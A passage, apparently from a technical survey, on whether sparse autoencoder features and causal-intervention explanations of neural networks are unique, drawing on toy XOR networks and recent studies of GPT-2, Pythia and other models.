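The second code can still be wrong. Suppose e₁ stands for "blue" and e₂ for "square", so that d stands for "blue square". If one part of the model wrote 2e₁ to the residual stream and another wrote e₂, the first code describes what happened, but the second has the lower L1 penalty. Leask and colleagues give a similar example with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can represent every coloured shape with six latents, two of which are active at a time. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, and only one is active at a time. This makes its codes sparser, so training tends to merge colour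 and shape.

The dictionary can also be ambiguous. Suppose the activations form a round cloud in a plane, such as a two-dimensional normal distribution with equal variance in every direction. Two perpendicular axes can reconstruct every point, with two latents per axis, one for each direction, because the coefficients cannot be negative. If we rotate the axes by any angle, the reconstruction is still perfect, and the number of active latents and the average sum of the coefficients stay the same. The loss is therefore equal at every angle, and the axes that training finds depend on the random seed.

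Sparse data remove this ambiguity. If every point lies on the horizontal or vertical axis, features along those axes can represent each point with one latent. Features along axes rotated by 45 degrees require two latents per point, and the sum of the coefficients for the point (1, 0) rises from 1 to 1.41.

The network may determine the angle even when the data don't. For example, a later layer might use only the horizontal direction, in which case a description based on the weights would identify that direction. The SAE's loss doesn't depend on later layers, so it has a symmetry that the network lacks.

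*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem about when sparse data determine a dictionary. The theorem relies on the spark condition, under which two different codes with at most k active atoms never produce the same vector. The three-atom dictionary satisfies this condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because the vector (2, 1) has two codes with at most two active atoms. If two dictionaries satisfy the condition and both reconstruct every vector in a suitable set exactly, using at most k atoms for each vector, then they are the same apart from the order and scale of their atoms.

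For m atoms, the suitable set contains k × C(m, k)² vectors, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms from m. With 16 atoms and k = 3, that is 940,800 vectors. With 16,384 atoms and k = 64, it is about 10³⁶³, far more than any training run could include. Fewer vectors may be enough in practice. Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on 50,000 vectors built from 16 known atoms, and the learned atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the true ones (1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular). The theorem shows that a dictionary can be unique even when it has more atoms than dimensions, but it does not guarantee this for language models, whose activations SAEs do not reconstruct exactly.

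### Stable dictionaries and stable codes

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines identifiability by comparing two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data from the same source. The method is nearly identifiable if reordering the second SAE's latents and possibly flipping their signs (a signed permutation) brings its dictionary and codes close to the first's. Two tolerances set how close they must be, so the definition means little unless both are small.

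The definition mentions codes separately because a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. Two SAEs could share the three-atom dictionary and differ only in their encoders:

- The first encoder has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so it gives (2, 1) the code (2, 1, 0).
- The second has rows (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0, √2), so it gives (2, 1) the code (1, 0, √2).

Both SAEs perfectly reconstruct any vector (a, b) with a ≥ b ≥ 0, but the "square" latent is active on (2, 1) in the first SAE and inactive in the second. An auditor checking whether the model had represented a square would therefore reach a different conclusion depending on which SAE they used.

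Nelson and colleagues prove a general version of this. For some dictionaries, given any continuous encoder, there is another encoder that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. Their proof uses an extreme dictionary whose atoms all lie in a k-dimensional subspace, so it shows that unstable codes are possible but doesn't show that they are common.

A condition from signal processing rules out such cases. A dictionary D has the restricted isometry property if it roughly preserves the length of every sparse code:

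(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Here Dz is the vector that the code z produces, and δ is less than 1. The two codes for (2, 1) differ by (1, 1, −√2), which has a squared length of 4. The dictionary maps this difference to zero, because both codes produce the same vector. A dictionary that roughly preserves lengths cannot map a nonzero vector to zero. This argument requires the property to hold for all the atoms that appear in either code, which here means all three.

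A dictionary of 4,096 atoms has more than 10⁹⁶ combinations of 40, too many to check. Nelson and colleagues therefore relax the condition to cover only combinations of atoms from pairs of codes that the SAE actually produces. If two SAEs satisfy the relaxed condition, reconstruct the data well, and have codes that vary enough from input to input, then their dictionaries and codes match up to a signed permutation, with an error that shrinks to zero as the reconstruction becomes perfect. While formalising the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, the researchers found that their original assumption about varied codes was too weak, and replaced it.

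They also changed the TopK SAE in three steps. First, they allowed negative coefficients, because ordinary dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms. They then added a penalty for violating the relaxed condition. Finally, they replaced the encoder with one that refines its code five times. On artificial data with randomly chosen atoms, the three changes together raised the overlap between the active latents of two runs from 0.11 to nearly 1. The results for layer 12 of Pythia-160M were less impressive:

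| SAE | Similarity of matched atoms | Overlap of active latents | Difference between codes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| With all three changes | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one. The last column gives the distance between the two codes as a fraction of their typical length.

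Each code has 40 active latents, so an overlap of 0.40 means that about 23 of them match. The ordinary TopK SAE therefore produced quite similar dictionaries but rather different codes, as the theorem allows. Negative coefficients raised the number of matches to about 31, and adding the penalty reduced this to about 28. With all three changes, slightly fewer latents matched than with the ordinary SAE, although the codes were more similar overall. On an image model, the penalty did help, and the overlap rose from 0.52 for the ordinary SAE to 0.59. Nelson and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining instability comes from training failing to find the best solution.

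### What changes with the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to make the paired directions as similar as possible, first using the encoder's directions and then the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. Only 30% of latents were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% between SAEs with about 33,000 latents trained on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Across nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

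Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found much more agreement. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 64 on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, about 10% reappeared in at most 5%, and the remaining 38% or so fell in between.

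These figures depend on how researchers count matches. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures. Suppose an SAE has four latents whose best matches in another SAE have decoder similarities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.72 and 0.30.

- The mean similarity is 0.72.
- The share of latents above 0.7 is 75%.
- If the encoder pairing gives the third latent a different partner, the share that meets Paulo and Belrose's standard is at most 50%.

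Song and colleagues report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This is a mean similarity, so it does not imply that 80% of the latents recur.

The average of 75% in GPT-2 is a share of latents above the threshold, so it is easier to compare with 30% and 42%. Paulo and Belrose's rule is stricter because the encoders must agree too. But they found that when the two pairings disagreed, the similarities were usually low in both, so this requirement may exclude few latents that would otherwise pass. Both teams found that one-to-one pairing gave almost the same results as taking each latent's nearest match.

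The experiments also differ, sometimes widely, in model, layer, dictionary size and number of active latents. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and with more active latents, and more overlap after longer training. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise found that raising the number of active latents from 32 to 80 lowered the share of stable latents, meaning those that reappeared in at least 95% of runs, from 62% to 50%. In their experiments, increasing the dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the share of unstable latents, those in at most 5% of runs, from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. An auditor therefore has to measure stability for her own SAE.

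More training helps only up to a point. In GPT-2, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The sparsity rule also affects stability. Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents, and 81% were stable at about the same sparsity as the TopK SAEs. This fits the example of (2, 1), where the sum of the coefficients decides between options that the number of atoms can't distinguish. But the ReLU SAEs accounted for less of the variation in the activations, 83% compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs.

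Song and colleagues found the opposite on their artificial data, where the average similarity to the true atoms was 0.97 for TopK SAEs and 0.63 for standard ones. However, they set k to 3, the number of atoms they had used to build each vector, and nobody knows the corresponding number for a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation with 128 true features in which TopK SAEs recovered 98% of the features with k = 20 but only 23% with k = 50.

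### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

To measure how much unstable latents contribute, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random groups of latents from the codes. They deleted four unstable latents for every stable one because an unstable latent is active on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for a stable one. Deleting the stable latents still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions from the reconstructed vectors. Unstable latents respond more often to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, while stable ones respond more often to phrases and meanings.

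A latent that fails to reappear in another run could be noise, or the other SAE might have divided the same part of activation space along different axes. To distinguish these possibilities, Gerasimov and colleagues found the few directions that best summarised the unstable latents from one run. Those directions summarised the unstable latents from another run almost as well, however many directions the researchers used. The individual latents change with the seed, but together they occupy much the same subspace.

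The researchers reproduced this pattern in artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in many different directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, while the 20 did so only about a quarter of the time. But the subspaces that the SAEs learned for those 20 were much more similar across runs than expected by chance.

In a case like this, an auditor may be able to name the plane even if she cannot name a direction within it. If u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, the matrix P = uuᵀ + vvᵀ projects any vector onto their plane, and any other pair of perpendicular unit vectors in that plane gives the same P. The vector (2, 1) has coordinates 2 and 1 on the original axes, and about 2.12 and 0.71 on axes at 45 degrees to them. The squares of the coordinates add up to 5 in both cases, so two auditors using different axes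 would disagree about the coordinates but agree that the vector has a length of √5 in that plane.

The subspace in GPT-2 is far less specific than a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated that the unstable atoms effectively use 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for stable atoms. Another auditor would learn very little from a name for a region that large. Dividing it into small subspaces with separate roles would be more useful, but the experiment did not test whether this is possible. The researchers also acknowledge that some unstable latents may have other causes.

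*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect smaller shared subspaces. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's activations for the days of the week form a loop, and that moving an activation gradually from Wednesday to Thursday changes the model's output smoothly. An SAE can represent a loop with a few latents that span its plane, or with many latents that each respond to a short stretch of it. If five latents spaced 72 degrees apart cover a circle, they cover it just as well after all five are rotated by 20 degrees. Two seeds can therefore produce different sets of latents for the same loop without either set being wrong.

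In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs mix these two solutions, with some latents redundant and others too narrow. They recommend searching for groups of latents that tend to activate together or exclude one another, and interpreting each group as a unit. An auditor who followed this advice would report the weekday loop and the latents that cover it, instead of a separate feature for each latent.

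A latent can also be unstable even when the data determine the underlying feature. The 20 features in the artificial plane were definite directions, but the SAEs failed to find them. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered them by taking inputs with one active unstable latent, subtracting what the stable latents explained, and clustering the remainders. This required knowing the number of features to look for, and using the recovered directions did not improve the SAE's reconstruction.

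If an auditor needs individual latents, she can use the ones that recur across training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. But all the original SAEs had the same number of latents, and a latent that recurs in SAEs of one size may be missing from SAEs of another.

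### What changes with the size of the dictionary

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete, and made up of features that cannot be divided further. To see whether SAEs find such a set, they compared eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, for layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" reports an experiment in which latents from a larger SAE were added to a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improved, the new latent carried information that the smaller SAE had lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, which was now counted twice. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. These latents tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its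 nearest latents in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3.

Larger dictionaries add missing features, but they also contain latents that seem to combine several features. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", to reconstruct the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. It rewrote the direction for Albert Einstein as a sum of directions for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with E. Given only descriptions of such parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts are informative, but the decomposition is rough, since the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the decoder directions.

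If an auditor reports an "Einstein" latent, a colleague using a smaller dictionary may find only several latents that together serve the same function. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size yields a complete set of indivisible features, and they advise choosing a size that suits the task. They studied only two models and did not include the largest SAEs, so their evidence does not rule out another method finding a canonical set.

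### Readable features from random networks

Researchers often judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations and how easily people or language models can describe its latents. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested these measures on Pythia models with random weights. A language model described each latent, and each description was scored on how well it predicted when the latent was active. For the larger models, the scores were close to those for trained models. The gap was wider for small ones.

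In a control experiment, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance. This suggests that much of the readable structure comes from the text itself. Even a random network processes a repeated word consistently, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word. Latents in every layer of the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range.

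Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, restricted the SAE instead of randomising the model. In one version, each atom had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. On Gemma-2-2B, this SAE scored 0.87 for readability, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. It also scored 0.73, compared with 0.72, on a test of changing one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others. So an SAE whose atoms depend heavily on its random seed can do almost as well on the usual tests as one that learns its atoms freely.

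Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. But three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The SAEs mostly found the common features, so good reconstruction is not a sign that the dictionary includes a rare feature an auditor is looking for.

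Recurrence across seeds is more informative than readability. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, even though descriptions of the latents could still score highly. Random networks are also a useful baseline for other measures. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained small networks to solve equations from physics. In a network for Burgers' equation, a linear readout of the last hidden layer accounted for 66% of the variation in one term of the equation. Such a readout accounted for less than 8% in 95% of the networks that had never trained on that equation.

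### The model's own units or one useful decomposition

Some researchers hope that SAEs will reveal the units in which a model computes. Song and colleagues say this first requires consistency across runs, and argue that a good choice of SAE can achieve it. But Paulo and Belrose conclude from their results that an SAE's latents are one useful way of dividing up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

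Two SAEs can both be right if they differ only in how they divide a subspace, because two pairs of axes can describe the same plane equally accurately. Nelson and colleagues argue that two SAEs cannot both be right if they reveal different mechanisms. But when only the division of the subspace differs, two auditors using these SAEs contradict each other only if each claims that the model itself uses her axes.

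Another possibility is that a best dictionary exists but training fails to find it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima of the loss, solutions that no small change improves. Better training might then lead different seeds to the same dictionary, though it would not help in the round cloud example, where every angle is equally good. Some latents in GPT-2 were still unstable after 10 billion tokens, so longer training alone is not enough, but this result does not show which explanation is correct.

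The evidence from GPT-2 supports a position between the two views. About half of the latents recur in nearly every run. These latents matter most for reconstruction and prediction, and they largely disappear when the model's weights are random. These results would be hard to explain if the dictionary were just an arbitrary division of the space. An auditor can describe such a latent to a colleague who trains a separate SAE, as long as the description includes the model, layer, training data, dictionary size and sparsity rule.

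But a latent can recur because every run uses the same sparsity rule. If that rule favours a "blue square" latent, the latent may appear every time even though the model handles colour and shape separately. Lamsiyah and colleagues also caution that recurrence alone does not validate a latent's meaning. To tell whether the model treats "blue square" as one feature or two, an auditor has to examine how later layers use it, which the SAE's loss does not measure.

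## Identifying components by intervening on them

An auditor can find out how later layers use a component by changing its value and watching the output. Many researchers also use the result to identify the component. They say a neuron or direction represents "the subject is plural" if changing it has the same effect on the model as changing the subject's number would. This description is only about causes and effects, so it still fits after someone reorders or rescales the neurons, and it does not depend on a choice of dictionary.

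### One intervention by hand

XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. This network computes it with two neurons:

- P = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- Q = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = P − 2Q, and the answer is 1 if y is above 0.5

| Input | P | Q | y | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor suspects that the network follows this algorithm: work out whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether both are (AND), then answer 1 if OR is true and AND is false. To test this, she needs an alignment map, which specifies the part of the network that carries each variable of the algorithm and how to read its value. She reads OR as true when P is above 0, and AND as true when Q is above 0.

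She performs an interchange intervention by running the network on (1, 0) but replacing Q with the value it takes on (1, 1). Now P = 1 and Q = 1, so y = −1 and the answer changes from 1 to 0. She makes the matching change in the algorithm, taking OR from (1, 0) and AND from (1, 1). Both are true, so the algorithm's answer is also 0. If she swaps P instead, she gets P = 2, Q = 0 and the answer 1. The matching swap leaves the algorithm's answer at 1 too, because OR is true for both inputs.

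Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. There are 16 ways to choose the two inputs, and either of two neurons can be swapped, which makes 32 swaps. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them, so the IIA is 100%. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if, under some alignment map, matching interventions always have matching effects. In practice, researchers test only values that some input would produce, as in this example.

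The proposal works well in this network. "The neuron whose swaps act like swaps of AND" fits Q and does not fit P.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under intervention does not always show where a variable is located in the network. A stricter notion, constructive abstraction, therefore divides the neurons into separate groups, one for each variable and one for the remaining neurons.

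### Two mechanisms in one network

Let us add two neurons that solve the same problem in another way:

- R = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is 1 only for (1, 0)
- S = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which is 1 only for (0, 1)
- y = P − 2Q + R + S

The answers stay the same. But the auditor might now look for a circuit, a part of the network that connects inputs to outputs and computes the answers by itself. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit, with everything else removed, gives a different answer from the whole network. Of the 16 subsets of these four neurons, six have an error of zero. Two of the six, {P, Q} and {R, S}, share no neurons and follow different algorithms.

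Interchange interventions reveal more than circuit error does. If the network computed "OR and not AND" with P and Q, as the auditor claims, then replacing P's value on (1, 0) with its value on (0, 0) would change the output to 0. The network still outputs 1, because R is active. The auditor's claim fails on two of the 32 swaps, so its IIA is 94%. A researcher who accepted 94% as sufficient would overlook half of the neurons.

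The same neuron can also have several readings. In the four-neuron circuit, P takes the values 0, 1 and 2. If the auditor counts only 0 as false, P stands for OR; if she counts both 0 and 1 as false, it stands for AND. A reading is consistent if running the network and then reading the result gives the same value as reading first and then running the algorithm. Both readings of P are consistent on all four possible inputs, because R and S are enough to determine the answer.

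### Counting the explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined how often this happens in trained networks, using networks small enough to check every candidate. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They removed every possible combination of its neurons and connections and found 85 circuits with zero error. They then listed the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

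They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for places where the network might carry it out. They tried only two algorithms for XOR, although they later found 56 of limited depth. The two algorithms had 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, not counting mappings that another one merely extends, and each algorithm fitted the network perfectly in more than one place.

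The totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat because they count a circuit and the same circuit with one idle neuron added as two, just like {P, Q} and {P, Q, R} in the hand-built network. But Méloux and colleagues report that most of the explanations are incompatible, and two different algorithms with perfect scores are enough to show that the criteria do not select a single algorithm.

The ambiguity was worse in larger networks. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

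*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports that training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations with each added gate, up to four. Beyond four, the number did not change significantly. Wider layers contain more equivalent circuits, and methods that make networks sparser do little to reduce their number. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway with many redundant circuits. Researchers can therefore extract many circuits from one underlying mechanism.

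### From toy networks to language models

Language models are much wider than these toy networks, which should increase the number of explanations, but they also learn far more tasks, which should reduce it. The toy results alone do not show which effect is larger.

Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network, with two layers of 128 neurons, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not enumerate all of its circuits, so they cut off and searched only a tiny part of it, the last few layers, which had three neurons each. They found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue through each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if it has any.

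Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits in GPT-2 that perform the same task, indirect object identification. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to" with "Ann". Their method finds one circuit, then searches for another with a penalty for reusing connections. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. They shared only 96 connections, about twice as many as expected by chance, given GPT-2's some 32,500 connections in this scheme. Across 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

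This is strong evidence that more than one part of GPT-2 fits the description "a sparse circuit that solves the task", but weaker evidence that GPT-2 normally runs many separate mechanisms. A search that can switch 32,500 connections on or off may assemble a working circuit from parts that do something else in the intact model. Setting everything else to zero also puts the remaining parts in conditions that never occur when the model runs normally.

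Whether an auditor calls a component essential can also depend on whether she counts one task or two. Chen and colleagues found a circuit of three connections that was right 86.7% of the time. When they excluded those connections, their search found no circuit above 80% for the whole task. But when they split the sentences into two patterns by which name is repeated, the search found good circuits for each pattern without those three connections.

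Other experiments test narrower claims. The company Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons such a group needs. He selected groups of 12 neurons in four pretrained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and measured the effect of all 4,096 subsets of each group.

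In the first experiment, a model chose the capital of a country from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions, the preference stayed the same. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so they supply something the model needs in general, and there is no sign that they represent anything about Paris in particular. The effect depends on how the neurons are altered, so zeroing alone could lead an auditor to conclude that they carry the answer.

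In the second experiment, the models answered two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from the first step ("Who is the main character?") into the run on the full question. This made the models prefer "Simba" to "Scar". The same method changed the preference on 28 of the 32 questions tested. A few neurons were often enough. In 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference.

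Sufficient sets that do not overlap can come from one mechanism. Suppose a model prefers the right answer by a margin of 3, and patching any one of four neurons lowers the margin by 2. Patching any two then reverses the preference, so there are six smallest sufficient sets, some of which do not overlap. Yet all four neurons contribute to one sum, and they can be named together as "the neurons that each lower the margin by 2 when patched". Yavuz's data look much like this. In a typical case, a scaled sum of single-neuron effects accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. Non-overlapping sufficient sets were also more common when the margin was small (13 of 15 questions) than when it was large (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data.

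As in the toy results, a group of neurons that changes a real language model's answer is often not the only one that does. But in Yavuz's study, much of this ambiguity seems to come from testing whether the answer flips. Measuring how much each neuron contributes leaves fewer possible groups. His results cover only neurons he had already selected, in small models and at the last position of the text.

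### When every algorithm fits

The alignment map is a more serious source of ambiguity. In the XOR example it was a simple threshold on one neuron. If any map is allowed, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it, with an IIA of 100%. Their theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs can go in a numbered list, as all finite texts can;
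- different inputs produce different activation vectors in every layer;
- in every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that leads to it;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm;
- the network solves the task.

We can see how this works in the two-neuron network. Suppose an extra first layer merely copies the two inputs, and P and Q then read the copies. Nothing in the copied layer computes OR or AND. But consider this alignment map:

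| Copied layer | OR entry | AND entry | Network's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

An OR entry of 1 or 1.5 means "true"; using two values distinguishes (1, 0) from (0, 1). To swap a variable, we look up the current vector, change one entry, and find what the new vector corresponds to in the table. For example, the input (0, 1) has the entries 1.5 and 0. If we replace its AND entry with the one from (1, 1), the entries become 1.5 and 1, which correspond to (2, 1). The network then outputs 0, as the algorithm does when OR and AND are both true.

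No input produces the last two vectors. The table includes them so that every swap has a defined result, and they work because both lead to the answer 0. All 32 swaps agree with the algorithm. The copied layer therefore passes the test for already containing OR and AND as separate variables, even though the table computes them.

Every input has its own activation vector, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from that vector and compute the algorithm's variables itself. It can then turn each swap of those variables' values into a vector that gives the required answer, because each possible answer has some vector that produces it.

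The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find one, using reversible neural networks as the non-linear maps. In Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, the maps reached an IIA of 100% on indirect object identification, even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. They could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learned the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

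The maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new material can therefore expose a map that, like the table above, has memorised its answers. However, the maps succeeded on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary split into training and test data is not enough.

### What a linear map rules out

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps. Distributed alignment search, a widely used method, applies a learned rotation to a layer's coordinates, assigns some of the new coordinates to each variable, and swaps their values between inputs.

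No rotation can make the copied layer pass as OR and AND. The network answers 1 exactly when the two copied entries add up to between 0.5 and 1.5. Start from (0, 0) and swap in OR from each of the other inputs. OR becomes true and AND stays false, so the answer should be 1 every time. If the direction for OR is at an angle θ to the first axis, the sum of the entries after the swap is:

- ½(1 + sin 2θ + cos 2θ) with OR from (1, 0)
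- ½(1 + sin 2θ − cos 2θ) with OR from (0, 1)
- 1 + sin 2θ with OR from (1, 1)

The first two sums both exceed 0.5 only if sin 2θ is above about 0.71, and the third stays below 1.5 only if sin 2θ is below 0.5. No angle satisfies both conditions, so the false claim fails the linear test, although it passed with the more flexible map.

But linear maps can still identify a variable that a layer has not computed. When a layer only copies the inputs, swapping its activations along the direction (1, 1) transfers the sum x₁ + x₂, and later neurons compute XOR from that sum. The swap therefore has the same effect as swapping the XOR result. An auditor can exclude this case by also requiring that a single threshold can read the variable. The sum is 0 or 2 when XOR is false and 1 when it is true, so no single threshold separates the two cases.

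In the language models, the linear maps gave more believable results than the non-linear ones. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, including before that point. The linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to 100% only at the end.

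Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the model represents the sentence pattern linearly, but say they cannot justify it formally. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

Linearity has some independent support. Neurons can easily detect a direction, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model in which a non-linear representation serves as a causal variable, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do contain such representations. The lack of examples is limited evidence, because most researchers have searched with linear tools. For now, linearity is an assumption that makes the test informative. An auditor who relies on it should say so, because a test that assumes linearity can't confirm it,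 even when the test succeeds.

### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Even when an intervention is linear and has exactly the expected effect, it may not reveal how the network normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and the output weights are (0, 2, 1). Only the third neuron carries x to the output. The first also varies with x, but its output weight is 0, and the second is always 0, so its large output weight has no effect.

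If we run the network on x = 1 and swap in the value from x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0), which ignores the third neuron, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the swap takes x from the first neuron and uses it to activate the second, which is inactive in normal runs. The direction therefore only appears to carry x. Makelov and colleagues call the second neuron a dormant pathway and the apparent finding an interpretability illusion.

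One proposed check is to split the direction into a part that affects the output of the next weights and a part that doesn't, then swap activations along the first part only. If most of the effect disappears, the direction is suspect.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied this check to the direction (0, 0, 1), the third neuron, which is the correct answer. The readable part of this direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the readable part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check rejects the correct direction. Wu and colleagues conclude that these effects are facts about the geometry of representations and that "illusion" is the wrong word for them.

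Wu and colleagues' calculation depends on leaving the readable part of the correct direction at its original length of about 0.45. They expected that stretching it to length 1 would make the loss larger, but stretching removes the loss and returns the output to 5. Even so, the check cannot separate the correct direction from the misleading one in this network. The readable part of the misleading direction also points along (0, 2, 1), so both directions give 5 after stretching. Without stretching, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is better than the correct direction's 1.8.

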